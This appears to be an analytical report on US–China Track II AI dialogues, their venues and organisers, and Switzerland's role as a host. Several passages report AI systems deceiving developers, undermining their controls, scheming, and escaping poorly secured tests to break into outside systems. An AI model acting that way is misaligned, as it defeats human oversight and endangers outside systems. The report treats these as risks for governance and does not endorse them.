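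The teams then met in Dubai in November 2025 and discussed AI and nuclear weapons, among other subjects, according to Tsinghua CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025). They were back in Munich by February 2026 to discuss losing control of AI systems and the misuse of those systems by non-state groups, according to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Hosts the XIV Round of "U.S.-China Dialogue on AI"* (2026).

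Like Venice, Munich is neutral only as a venue, and its main attraction may have been convenience. Kahl said the 2025 round would take place on the sidelines of the Munich Security Conference, a yearly gathering of ministers, officers and experts. Many participants probably had other reasons to be in town, which saves money and makes a private meeting less conspicuous.

Geneva is not one of the four published locations. Edelman and Xiao appeared there together in June 2026, but in public, at a conference on AI, security and ethics run by the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR. Hass called their joint appearance "a powerful visual". Edelman told the audience that governments could not keep up with the technology and needed to discuss it, both between Washington and Beijing and more widely. Geneva helped the dialogue by giving it an international audience, which is nearly the opposite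 of giving it a discreet place to meet.

### Geneva's own mediators

The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a Geneva organisation founded in 1999, specialises in private talks. It has more than 300 staff and has worked in China since 2008. According to Tsinghua CISS's *Summary and Key Outcomes China–Europe Track II Dialogue* (2026), the Centre and CISS held four dialogues on AI and international security in 2024 and 2025. The experts worked through cases such as a military AI system that mistakes a civilian ship for a threat.

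But the participants came from China and Europe, and CISS lists Brookings as its partner for the American dialogue. The centre also did not always bring its guests to Geneva. Tsinghua CISS's *The Fourth Round of the China-Europe Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) places that round in Munich on 12 February, the day before the Brookings round opened in the same city. Tsinghua's experts could therefore attend both on one trip.

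No published evidence shows that the centre, or any other Swiss organisation, has run a US–China dialogue on AI. One may have taken place without publicity, since the centre prides itself on low-key work. The two meetings of 2023 are the only US–China talks on AI in Geneva that a private mediator is known to have convened.

### Officials in Vienna and Malta

Officials also sometimes prefer a quiet third country. An expert at the United States Institute of Peace notes that Sullivan and Wang held several back-channel meetings in such countries. Public meetings between senior officials on critical security matters had become rare after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan and the Chinese spy balloon that crossed the United States in early 2023.

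Sullivan and Wang met for two days in Vienna in May 2023. BNN Bloomberg's *White House's Sullivan, China's Wang Yi Met for Talks in Malta* lists Ukraine, Taiwan and regional issues as the subjects of that meeting. AI came up at their next meeting, in Malta that September, according to Daily Journal's *Biden's national security adviser holds two days of talks in Malta*. BusinessLIVE (2023) reports that the Malta talks lasted about 12 hours and that the Americans said they were ready to work with China on AI. Two months later, AI was on the agenda when the two presidents met in California.

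Meeting in a third country meant that neither man had to visit the other, but it is less clear that they needed a neutral venue. The White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's Meeting with Chinese Communist Party* (2023) mentions that Blinken and three other senior Americans had recently met their counterparts in Beijing. A visit by Sullivan would have attracted more attention, but it was a realistic option.

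### Evidence that a meeting depended on its place

A sceptic can object that secrecy makes the claim hard to test. Outsiders rarely hear about people who refused to travel or meetings that collapsed for want of a venue. The people who know are mostly organisers and participants, who have a stake in the answer. Secrecy is a good explanation for the lack of evidence, but that lack still doesn't support the claim.

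The view that a neutral venue makes meetings possible would be close to proven if a company had refused an invitation to Beijing but accepted the same invitation to Geneva, or if an organiser's letters showed that visas or a government's objections had ruled out other cities. A long-running dialogue could also test the view, if participants dropped out when it moved to China or the United States and returned when it moved away again. Nobody has published such evidence about the Geneva meetings of 2023.

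The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue allows only part of that test. According to Tsinghua CISS, nearly 40 people attended in Munich in 2025, more than 30 in Dubai and over 40 in Munich in 2026. Attendance was therefore at most slightly lower outside Europe, and scheduling conflicts could explain the difference. But both cities are in third countries, so the figures can't show how many people would have come to Beijing or Washington. Xiao and Zhu come closest to direct testimony when they link meeting in third countries with the dialogue's survival in bad times, but they do not claim that either team would have refused to visit the other.

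Other groups have met without a neutral venue, either in China or online. The Wire China (2024) reports that half a dozen of America's most senior retired officers quietly met retired Chinese officers in Beijing in November 2023. Inter Mediate, a private mediation organisation based in Britain, helped run a dialogue on AI and nuclear security in Beijing in December 2025, according to CUSEF (2025), a foundation that supported the dialogue. Several of the scientists' meetings also took place in China. CPIFA's *The Third Meeting of the China-U.S. AI Track Two Dialogue Held Successfully* (2025) describes a meeting by video link.

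The Brookings and Tsinghua teams also met online during the pandemic. Meserole thinks this worked because the participants already knew each other from dinners and side conversations. If he is right, people need to meet in person at some point, though not necessarily in a neutral country.

These cases are evidence against any general claim that American and Chinese experts need neutral ground, but they are weaker evidence about company staff. Pentagon and White House officials had asked the retired officers to sound out the Chinese side, so the officers could answer anyone who questioned their loyalty. An OpenAI researcher in July 2023 may have had no such protection, and a trip to Beijing could have alarmed an employer with valuable secrets.

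So meeting in a third country probably did make it easier for the companies to accept. The host still had little bargaining power, because the Shaikh Group could probably have moved the meeting to Vienna or Singapore.

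## The view that organisers shape the substance: scientists' dialogues near Oxford, in Venice and in London

If the Shaikh Group could have moved its meetings out of Geneva, any influence they brought probably belonged to the group and not to Switzerland. But the group published nothing, so outsiders can't compare its plans with its results. IDAIS, the scientists' dialogue series, allows a better test of whether an organiser gains influence by choosing the guests and drafting the text, because participants have signed and published a statement each time.

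Mostly the same people have run all five meetings, two in England, two in China and one in Italy. IDAIS names four scientists as conveners of the first meeting: Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu who now works at Tsinghua. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. FAR.AI, an American nonprofit, organised the first meeting, and its offshoot, the Safe AI Forum, organised the other four. IDAIS says the forum takes no money from corporate AI labs but does not name the forum's donors.

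### Ditchley Park and Beijing

The first meeting ran from 18 to 20 October 2023 at Ditchley Park, according to Tsinghua University's *Dean Ya-Qin Zhang Jointly Convened the International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023). Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* mistakenly places it at Bletchley Park, where the British government held its AI summit less than two weeks later. The scientists had the summit in mind when they published their statement the day before it opened, and one of their aims was to inform talks between governments.

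More than 20 people attended. Of the 19 who signed the statement, only four worked in China. In the statement, which CHAI published in English and Chinese, they asked governments to monitor large data centres and to make developers register powerful models, including open-source copies, and submit to outside audits. They also called for "red lines" for AI systems and the rapid shutdown of every copy of any system that crossed one. They asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, and government agencies to fund safety research in the same proportion.

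The Ditchley group did not specify the red lines. That happened in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, where the local partner was the Beijing Academy of AI, a research institute whose chairman had signed at Ditchley. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), about 25 people agreed on five things that no AI system should do:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help
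- take actions that unduly increase its own power
- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction
- carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might do any of these

They repeated the requests for registration and for a third of research budgets. They also proposed that a country lose access to global markets if an international audit found that its AI rules fell short.

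On the second day the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the AI developer 01.AI. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), FAR.AI's account of the meeting, describes the officials as enthusiastic but does not name them, and organisers have an interest in reporting a good reception.

### Venice's three proposals

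The agenda for Venice came from the scientists' earlier meeting in Beijing. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* describes the September 2024 meeting in Venice as focused on how to enforce the red lines set in Beijing. The scientists spent the first day on subjects such as warning thresholds and verification, and presented their statement to a group of policymakers on the second. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), they asked states to treat AI safety as an area for cooperation, separate from their wider rivalry over AI, and made three proposals.

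One proposal was for emergency preparedness. Each country would have an authority able to detect and respond to AI incidents. An international body would bring these authorities together to agree on registration, incident reporting, contingency plans and "tripwires", or warning signs that call for action. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar who has signed several of the statements, explained the need to Tobin by imagining a catastrophe six months away and asking "who are you going to call?"

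Another was a "safety assurance framework", under which a developer whose model passed a set level of capability would have to make a "safety case" before releasing it. This would be a quantitative analysis good enough to convince the scientific community that the design was safe. Independent auditors would check the developer's claims, and monitoring would continue after release. Less capable models would need only limited testing.

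The scientists also wanted governments and philanthropists to pay for research on verification. A state that signs an AI agreement needs to know whether the other side is keeping it, preferably without seeing that side's commercial secrets. The statement mentions audits, software records and mechanisms built into AI chips as possible methods.

### Shanghai and London

The Shanghai meeting took place from 22 to 25 July 2025, just before China's main AI conference. The local partners were the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which Yao heads. IDAIS calls the Safe AI Forum the host, but the Chinese news report *AI教父”辛顿, 姚期智等科学家:确保高级人工智能系统的对齐与人类控制,保障人类福祉* (Huanqiu, 2025) lists the forum and both local partners as joint organisers, with Yao's institute first.

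The subject was AI systems that deceive people and might escape human control. The signatories called for safety assurance from developers, red lines that outsiders could verify, and research on systems that are safe by design. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) notes that much of this repeated earlier statements, but that the scientists now thought some existing systems were able and inclined to undermine their developers' controls. Concordia AI is a Chinese AI safety group whose chief executive also signed, so it is not an outside observer.

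The Safe AI Forum and the University of Oxford's Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative ran the London meeting at the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, from 17 to 19 April 2026. Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) contains the scientists' full statement, which is narrower and much more detailed than the earlier ones. They predicted that within a year terrorists, criminals and even lone individuals with very limited means would gain some of the cyberattack capabilities of states. They thought some damage was already likely, because AI systems could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and web browser.

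The scientists therefore wanted governments to protect critical infrastructure quickly and to build their own capacity to test AI systems. Developers would give trusted defenders early access to new models so that the defenders could fix flaws first. A legal agreement would require testing and a delayed release for any model with dangerous enough cyber capabilities, because the scientists thought voluntary promises would not be enough. They considered this especially important for open-weight models, which anyone can download and the developer cannot recall.

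The scientists expected biological misuse to follow more slowly. They reported that in two years the most advanced AI systems had gone from scoring well below experts with doctorates to outperforming them on some laboratory questions. Their proposals included filtering dangerous biological information out of training data and requiring companies that make synthetic DNA to screen orders. Loss of control, the main subject in Shanghai nine months earlier, appears in the London text only as one of the further risks ahead.

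### Writing a statement in three days

The organisers have described the drafting only in outline. Participants start with talks and discussions on technical risks and regulation. The discussions become the basis of a text, which was ready to show visitors by the second day in Beijing and Venice but took all three days in London. Publication took longer, with the Ditchley statement coming out 11 days after the meeting ended.

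The organisers probably brought a draft, or at least a detailed outline, to some of these meetings. Without one, about 25 people in Beijing would have had to agree on five prohibitions, a system of regulation and a research programme in one day, while also presenting their own work. The organisers also had chances to prepare. For example, Fynn Heide, who runs the Safe AI Forum, took a delegation to see Yao at Tsinghua the month before the London meeting. The university describes the visit as an academic exchange on AI safety, and it's unknown whether they discussed the statement.

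"Consensus" here means agreement among the people who sign. A government can hold up a whole treaty over a sentence it dislikes, but a scientist who dislikes a sentence in an IDAIS statement can decline to sign, and some who attended at Ditchley did not sign. The organisers can therefore keep a contested sentence if they accept losing a signature or two. They have much less freedom to do this if Yao or another leading Chinese participant objects, since a statement without Chinese names would lose most of its value.

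The organisers also endorse the statements by signing them. In Venice, Heide signed with three colleagues from the Safe AI Forum and the chief executive of FAR.AI.

The best evidence of the organisers' influence is what the statements leave out. Guest and colleagues, Heide among them, had advised organisers to say little about military uses. The texts from Ditchley, Beijing, Venice and London do not cover autonomous weapons, AI in nuclear command or American limits on chip sales to China. The London scientists dealt only with attacks by "non-state actors", so they did not have to discuss American and Chinese state hacking.

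Other organisers have produced different discussions, sometimes with the same people. Fu Ying, who helped to found the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue on military AI, also signed the IDAIS statements in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. She presumably held similar opinions in both series, so the organisers' choice of subject explains at least part of the difference between the discussions. But people also choose which meetings to attend, and someone worried about runaway AI is more likely to accept an invitation to discuss it.

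### Five texts side by side

The table compares the meetings. IDAIS's and CHAI's published lists of signatories differ by a name or two, so some of the totals are approximate.

| Meeting | Partners | Signatories (based in China) | Main subject | Officials present or briefed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, October 2023 | CHAI, Ditchley Foundation | 19 (4) | Registration, audits and shutdown | None named |
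| Beijing, March 2024 | Beijing Academy of AI | About 25 (13) | Five red lines | Senior Chinese officials |
| Venice, September 2024 | Berggruen Institute | About 33 (12) | Emergency plans, safety cases and verification | Policymakers, mostly unnamed |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Shanghai AI Laboratory | About 32 (15) | Deception and loss of control | Senior Chinese officials |
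| London, April 2026 | Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Include the four conveners | Cyberattack and biological misuse | None named |

It is hard to find anything that the two Chinese statements share and the three European ones lack, though there should be something if the place shaped the text. The request for a third of research budgets appears in the Ditchley and Beijing texts, five months apart, and became "a significant fraction" in the Venice text. Registration appears in all three of these texts but not in the London one. The idea of red lines came up first in England, and the scientists returned to it in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. The phrase "global public good", which gave the Venice statement its title, was already in the Ditchley text.

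The Chinese government's preferences did not obviously shape the Beijing text either. The scientists called for multilateral institutions but did not mention the UN, which China wants to lead AI governance. They also warned of existential risks, which Chinese officials in Geneva reportedly dismissed as academic two months later.

The spelling doesn't follow the venue either. The Ditchley statement, written in England, has the American "centers", while the scientists in Shanghai used the British "emphasise". This minor detail probably reflects who edited the English more than where the scientists met.

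Local partners may matter more than places, though the evidence is mixed. The Shanghai AI Laboratory was working on deception at the time of the Shanghai meeting, and that week it released a framework for managing AI risks, written with Concordia AI, that covers AI systems that scheme against their developers. The laboratory may therefore have encouraged the meeting's focus on deception. But deception was already on the Beijing list of red lines, so the organisers had their own reason to return to it.

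The Ditchley Foundation seems not to have influenced the substance. Its stated purpose is the "renewal of democratic societies, states and alliances", but the Ditchley statement does not mention democracy. The partners are also hard to separate from the organisers, because most come from the same circle. Russell heads CHAI and Yao heads the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute. Robert Trager, who directs the Oxford Martin initiative, had signed the statements in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai before the initiative helped to run the London meeting.

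The date and the state of the technology explain more. By the time of the Venice meeting, governments had held two AI summits and set up the first AI safety institutes, and the scientists asked them to build on both. The Shanghai statement followed new evidence that AI systems could deceive their developers. By April 2026 the most capable systems could do coding work in hours that would take a team of experts weeks, and the scientists turned their attention to cyberattacks. They would probably have worried about cyberattacks that spring even if they had met in Beijing or Venice.

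An open letter from later that year supports this reading. In October 2026 about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Bengio, called for rules on AI systems capable of cyberattacks, according to *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). The letter needed no venue, yet its subject overlapped heavily with that of the London dialogue. But the signatories were reacting to several incidents in which AI models had got out of poorly secured tests and broken into outside systems, whereas the London scientists had concentrated on malicious people.

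The letter's signatories also wanted an international body to oversee safety standards, as the scientists in Venice and Shanghai had. The London scientists asked governments to coordinate but did not propose a new body. Bengio signed both documents, so he had evidently not given up on the idea. Perhaps others in London objected, or the organisers wanted to ask for things that governments could do quickly. Either way, the participants and organisers influenced the statement in ways that the state of the technology can't explain.

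The five meetings cannot show whether organisers shape the substance of the texts. The place, partner, date, technology and guest list all changed each time, so any difference between two texts has several possible causes. The texts are also not independent, because the groups overlapped and each started from what earlier ones had agreed. In Beijing, the signatories promised to extend their list of red lines at future meetings.

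It also can't prove that the organisers caused the similarities. The same organisers ran every IDAIS meeting, so there is none without them to compare. The four conveners, whose reputations bring in the other scientists, may explain some of the similarities. A better test would have another organiser invite the same people to discuss the same subject in the same month, but nobody is likely to fund that.

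### What the place did change

The venue seems to have affected who signed and who listened. People based in China made up about half of the signatories in Beijing and Shanghai, but only about a fifth at Ditchley and a little over a third in Venice. This may be because people can more easily attend meetings in their own country, or because the Chinese partners helped choose the guests.

Chinese companies were also better represented in Beijing than in Venice. The Beijing signatories included the chief executives of two Chinese AI companies, Zhipu AI and RealAI, and Li Hang, the head of research at ByteDance, which had stayed away from the private Geneva talks of 2023. In Venice only one signatory, Zhipu AI's chief scientist, held a post at a Chinese AI company, according to the list in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*.

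Not everyone had to attend in person. Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, joined the Venice meeting remotely, and Bengio joined the Shanghai meeting remotely. Concordia AI thinks that Hinton's July 2025 trip to Shanghai was his first visit to China. If so, he also joined the Beijing meeting remotely. But in Shanghai he met the city's party secretary, who is one of China's 24 most senior officials, and a vice minister of science and technology. A video call would probably not have given him that access.

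In both Chinese cities, the scientists presented their finished statement to senior officials, so the officials probably did not change the wording at those sessions. They may have influenced it earlier, since some of the Chinese institutions involved receive state money and advise the government. Two signatories in Shanghai worked for the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-affiliated think tank that helps set AI standards.

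No comparable session with British or Italian officials is on record. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, is the only guest IDAIS names for the second day in Venice. The Venice signatories included a serving official from Singapore's media and technology regulator and the German chair of a European standards committee on AI. At Ditchley, the closest link to the British state was Sana Khareghani, who had once run the government's Office for AI. So, as far as anyone has reported, only the Chinese meetings gave the scientists access to the host government.

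### The British and Italian states

Neither the British nor the Italian government appears as an organiser, funder or participant in the accounts of these meetings. FAR.AI both organised and facilitated the Ditchley meeting, according to *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety*. All the partners in Europe were private bodies or university institutes. Britain and Italy admitted the foreign participants, as they would for any conference.

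Britain may have influenced the Ditchley meeting by organising the Bletchley summit, which gave the scientists a deadline and an audience. That influence would have come from the summit and not from the meeting's location, since the scientists could have met in another country and still written to the summit.

Britain and China also began a formal government dialogue on AI in 2025, separate from the London meeting. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* suggests that it could keep China in touch with a major Western country while the official US–China talks were stalled. British officials can raise whatever they like there because Britain is one of the two parties, and they didn't need to host American and Chinese scientists to get that opportunity.

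### Agreement among people who already agreed

Critics can say that IDAIS organisers get consensus by inviting people who already agree. Seven people signed all four statements from 2023 to 2025, including the four conveners and the heads of FAR.AI and the Safe AI Forum. Hinton and Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun, who signed none of the four statements. LeCun argues that recent AI security incidents mostly reflect engineering failures, not existential risks. It is unclear whether the organisers invited him, but a statement he had to accept would surely have been weaker.

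The guest lists are also geographically narrow. None of the institutions that IDAIS lists for the signatories of its first four statements is in Africa, Latin America or India. Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) complains that a handful of states, companies and well-known technologists dominate high-level meetings on AI, but it praises the Beijing dialogue as proof that scientists can talk despite their governments' rivalry.

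This criticism is consistent with the view that organisers shape the substance, since choosing the guests is one of the main ways they do it. But it makes the statements weaker evidence of scientific opinion, and it raises the question of whether participants changed their minds at the meetings or only signed what they already believed.

Defenders can reply that people who agree about a danger may still disagree about what to do, particularly when some are Chinese and others American. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who was not at the Venice meeting, told Tobin that each country fears the other will race ahead if it slows down for safety. Chinese and American scientists who sign a call for audits and verification have at least agreed on a remedy that would apply to both countries. It is harder to know whether they needed three days together to do that. The scientists behind the October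 2026 letter agreed on several measures without a retreat, though their list was shorter.

Like other Track II texts, the statements also bind nobody. Most of their important sentences are recommendations about what states or developers "should" do. Carnegie Endowment (2024) took a more favourable view and called the scientists' proposals actionable, but its president had signed the Venice statement the month before. An organiser can influence the wording of such a text without influencing a government.

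Most leading AI companies are also missing from the signatories. Anthropic is the main exception among American developers, because Sam Bowman, a member of its technical staff, signed in Venice and Shanghai. An adviser to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, also signed in Shanghai. Nobody listed as working for OpenAI, Google, Meta, Alibaba or Tencent signed any of the first four statements. Some Chinese executives heard the proposals in Beijing and Shanghai but did not sign them. The organisers may prefer to keep companies at a distance, since a statement calling for regulation is more credible when the companies it would regulate did not help to write it. But developers would have to carry out many of the proposals, such as safety cases and delayed releases, and the organisers have not persuaded most of them to sign.

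## The view that hosting builds standing over time: Switzerland and Geneva

A country that changes nothing at one meeting may still gain influence by hosting many. Its diplomats get to know the visitors, its officials learn how to run difficult talks, and other governments may turn to it when they need help. If influence grows this way, Switzerland's long record as a host is a better test than a single event such as the official AI talks of May 2024. Switzerland has hosted international organisations and conferences for 160 years, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Message concernant les mesures à mettre en œuvre pour renforcer le rôle* (2025), in which the government asks parliament for host-state funding from 2026 to 2029.

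### From one meeting to the next

The Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs (FDFA) claims that Switzerland's tradition of good offices "opens doors for other areas of foreign policy". According to Swissinfo's *Why does Switzerland host peace talks?*, hosting gives the country access to people in power in capitals such as Washington. Sabina Stein, deputy head of a mediation support team at the university ETH Zurich, told Swissinfo that Switzerland has used mediation to increase its influence and leverage. People who do or fund this work have reason to think well of it, so specific examples are more useful than their general claims.

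Axios' *The Swiss role in U.S. diplomacy flies under the radar* (2021) describes how Wendy Sherman, who led the American team in the Iran nuclear talks in Geneva, became friends with Livia Leu, then the Swiss ambassador to Iran. By 2021 Sherman was the US deputy secretary of state and Leu was a senior official in Bern. Leu's first working trip outside Europe in that job was to see Sherman in Washington. Hosts hope for this kind of contact, but Leu had been posted to Tehran, so the friendship may owe as much to Swiss diplomacy in Iran as to the venue.

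Hosting also builds experience. Axios reports that the head of protocol at the Swiss foreign ministry organised the Biden–Putin summit of June 2021 in eight days. A country that rarely receives presidents would probably have needed longer.

The best case of hosting that led to influence over a text dates from 1949, when Switzerland organised the diplomatic conference that adopted the four Geneva Conventions on the protection of war victims. It also convened the conferences that produced the additional protocols of 1977 and 2005, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Rapport sur la politique extérieure 2025*. But Switzerland was the organiser as well as the host. It had also been the home of the Red Cross since 1863, which gave it decades of standing in that field, and it has nothing comparable in AI.

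A more recent example comes from Switzerland's term on the UN Security Council in 2023 and 2024, when its diplomats led the negotiation of a council statement that for the first time recognised the role of science in the council's work. They drew on GESDA, a Geneva foundation that the Swiss government and the canton had set up in 2019 to forecast scientific breakthroughs. Switzerland influenced this text as a council member rather than as a host. Its reputation as a host may have helped it win the seat, although Malta, which has no comparable institutions, won one for the same two years.

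The American talks with Iran in June 2026 suggest that even long-established standing may not lead to a place in later talks. Switzerland has represented American interests in Iran since 1980, after the two countries broke off relations, and it hosted the nuclear talks between 2008 and 2015. Yet Qatar and Pakistan mediated when US Vice-President JD Vance met Iranian officials at the Bürgenstock, a Swiss mountain resort. Switzerland provided security, with up to 2,000 soldiers and police, Swissinfo reported. Qatar, whose sovereign wealth fund owns the resort, paid for the venue.

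### What the government pays for

The host-state budget shows what Swiss officials think they are buying. The Federal Council asked for 130.4 million Swiss francs over four years.

| Purpose, 2026–29 | Million francs |
|---|---|
| Buildings and conference facilities | 44.0 |
| Receiving organisations, delegations and conferences | 33.1 |
| Urgent measures in 2026 | 21.5 |
| Governance of new technologies | 13.6 |
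| Partnerships and knowledge platforms | 10.4 |
| Protecting the outside of organisations' premises | 7.8 |

Only about 1.5 million francs a year of this goes to UN-backed peace talks and conferences of international organisations combined, although other departments can add money, for example for security. The government's package for International Geneva, the official name for the city's cluster of international bodies, is larger. The Swiss Federal Council's *The Federal Council is investing a quarter of a billion Swiss francs* (2025) puts it at 269 million francs, including a loan for renovating buildings. It lists the governance of AI among the problems the government wants Geneva to help solve.

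The money is partly meant to defend Geneva's position as a host. International organisations are short of funds, and some are considering moving to cheaper cities. Doha, Riyadh, Stockholm and Luxembourg have already won new bodies or large conferences that might have gone to Switzerland. In parliament, some parties tried to halve the main credit of 122.6 million francs and the left tried to raise it to 152.6 million, but both attempts failed, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland raises funding for International Geneva*.

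In 2028 the government will judge the results by three criteria: the number of international bodies, their jobs and their conferences; the number of UN members with representations in Geneva; and the host state's visibility and reputation. The Federal Council adds that the relevance of the organisations matters more than their number. None of the criteria measures whether Switzerland changed an agenda or a text.

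There are other good reasons to host. The international public sector spends about 4 billion francs a year in Switzerland, and the country's export-dependent economy benefits from predictable international rules. These benefits may justify the budget by themselves, and Switzerland would get them even if its diplomats took no part in the talks.

### What Geneva offers besides rooms

Of the 193 UN member states, 183 have permanent representations in Geneva, including the United States and China. Both countries keep diplomats there all year who work on trade, disarmament and technical standards. A visiting delegation can use their offices and secure communications, and the resident diplomats can follow up after the talks. Any capital with large US and Chinese embassies offers some of this, but few have as many specialists in international rules.

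The International Telecommunication Union's yearly AI for Good summit, which the Swiss government co-hosts, gives Americans and Chinese a reason to come to Geneva. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Chinese state-affiliated think tank used the July 2026 summit to launch an initiative on testing AI models. A new commission attached to the summit includes executives from Nvidia, Microsoft and Anthropic. UNIDIR's conference had also given members of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue a reason to come a month before the summit.

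Geneva also hosted the first session of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance on 6 and 7 July 2026. The General Assembly created the Dialogue so that all member states could discuss the subject together. More than 170 countries and 4,200 participants took part, according to *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, an account by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). The agenda covered AI's opportunities, unequal access to the technology, safety and human rights.

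Tanner and colleagues describe US participation as working-level. Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, gave a speech about AI adoption, economic growth and protecting liberty. The EU sent a director-general, a senior civil servant. China's level of participation is unclear because neither the EU's account nor that of IISD, a research institute that reports on UN meetings, mentions a Chinese representative. China evidently does not intend to leave AI governance to Geneva. Later that month, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed and hopes to base there.

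Switzerland did not run the Global Dialogue either. Diplomats from El Salvador and Estonia chaired it, and consultations with governments and others shaped the programme. The second session will be in New York in May 2027, and no further session has a mandate yet. So the institutions are an asset to Geneva, but they only partly belong to the Swiss government. It can subsidise rents and pay for research, but the UN's members decide what the institutions do.

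Switzerland's Federal Council repeats an estimate that half of the world's digital policy is negotiated in Geneva. The estimate comes from the Geneva Internet Platform, which the Swiss government funds. That share is hard to measure, and it has little bearing on American and Chinese policy on advanced AI, most of which the two governments make at home.

### The summit planned for 2027

Switzerland will have much more control over the 2027 Geneva AI Summit, the fifth in the series of global meetings that began at Bletchley Park. The Federal Council decided in June 2025 to seek to host it. President Guy Parmelin announced it at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, calling Geneva "the epicentre of multilateralism", according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026). The United Arab Emirates will host the 2028 summit.

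The Geneva AI Summit will take place on 21 and 22 June 2027 at Palexpo, a conference centre near the airport. In August 2026 the Swiss government appointed Fabiola Gianotti, former head of the physics laboratory CERN, to lead the preparations. In *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), the Swiss Federal Council estimates that the main event will cost about 6 million francs and promises that sponsors will not influence the agenda.

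The theme of the 2027 Geneva summit is "Bridging Innovation and Trust". Its two priorities, AI as a source of prosperity for everyone and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI, are broad enough for almost any government to accept. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) explains that the organisers want to leave room for new developments in AI, which is sensible ten months ahead. Albert Rösti, the minister whose department leads the work, was a little more specific, saying that Switzerland wants to establish stable processes for international dialogue on AI, according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda*. He also called Geneva "the natural home for this work".

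The organisers are collecting ideas before the summit. ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap GenAI Zurich Checkpoint Report* (2026) summarises a round table and 55 written submissions, and a series of approved events called "Road to Geneva" runs until the summit. Running such a process lets a host decide which proposals reach the programme. Earlier hosts seem to have used this power. India's summit used the slogan "AI for all", and the New Delhi declaration emphasised inclusion and the leadership of developing nations, according to NDTV's *Switzerland To Host Next AI Summit, Keen To Learn From India*.

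The summit is therefore Switzerland's best opportunity to turn its standing into influence over an AI text. But Switzerland's power there will come from organising a meeting of many governments, and it may not carry over to talks between Washington and Beijing. One early sign of whether it does will be the rank of the people the two governments send.

### Hospitality and tariffs in 2025

The US–China trade talks in Geneva on 10 and 11 May 2025 are a rough test of what a host gets in return. In early April, President Donald Trump had announced a 31% tariff on Swiss goods, a higher rate than Switzerland's neighbours faced, and then suspended it for 90 days. Meanwhile, the United States had raised tariffs on Chinese goods to as much as 145%, and China had raised tariffs on US goods to as much as 125%.

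Swiss ministers worked to bring the tariff talks to Geneva. The foreign ministry confirmed that it had contacted both governments to persuade them to meet there, according to Swissinfo's *China–US tariff talks place Swiss diplomacy on centre stage*. Foreign minister Ignazio Cassis made an unplanned stop in Beijing in April, and two colleagues went to the United States. No one has reported nearly as large a Swiss role in the AI talks a year earlier.

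*Thank Switzerland for the China-US Tariff Truce* (2025), an opinion piece in The Diplomat, is probably too generous in crediting this "shuttle diplomacy" with bringing the two sides to the table and perhaps sparing the world a recession. Before the talks, each government insisted that the other had asked for them. China's commerce ministry said American officials had sent messages through "various channels", which might include a Swiss one, but US Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the Chinese were reaching out. Both governments also had strong economic reasons to meet.

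The venue may still have helped. Zhiwu Chen, a finance professor at the University of Hong Kong, told Swissinfo that neither side wanted to look weak at home, so they chose a neutral third country. The talks produced a 90-day tariff truce.

Switzerland also got access to US officials who were well placed to help with its tariff problem. On the eve of the talks, Parmelin, then economy minister, and Karin Keller-Sutter, then president, met US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer in Geneva. *Swiss president* (Dupont, 2025) reported that they agreed to speed up Swiss–US tariff talks.

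Twelve weeks later, on 31 July, the United States set the tariff on Swiss goods at 39%, eight percentage points above the rate that had alarmed the Swiss in April. The tariff took effect in August, and in November 2025 Washington agreed to lower it to 15%. Swiss companies promised to invest $200 billion in the United States. The terms dealt with investment and market access, so Switzerland seems to have won the reduction through ordinary economic concessions.

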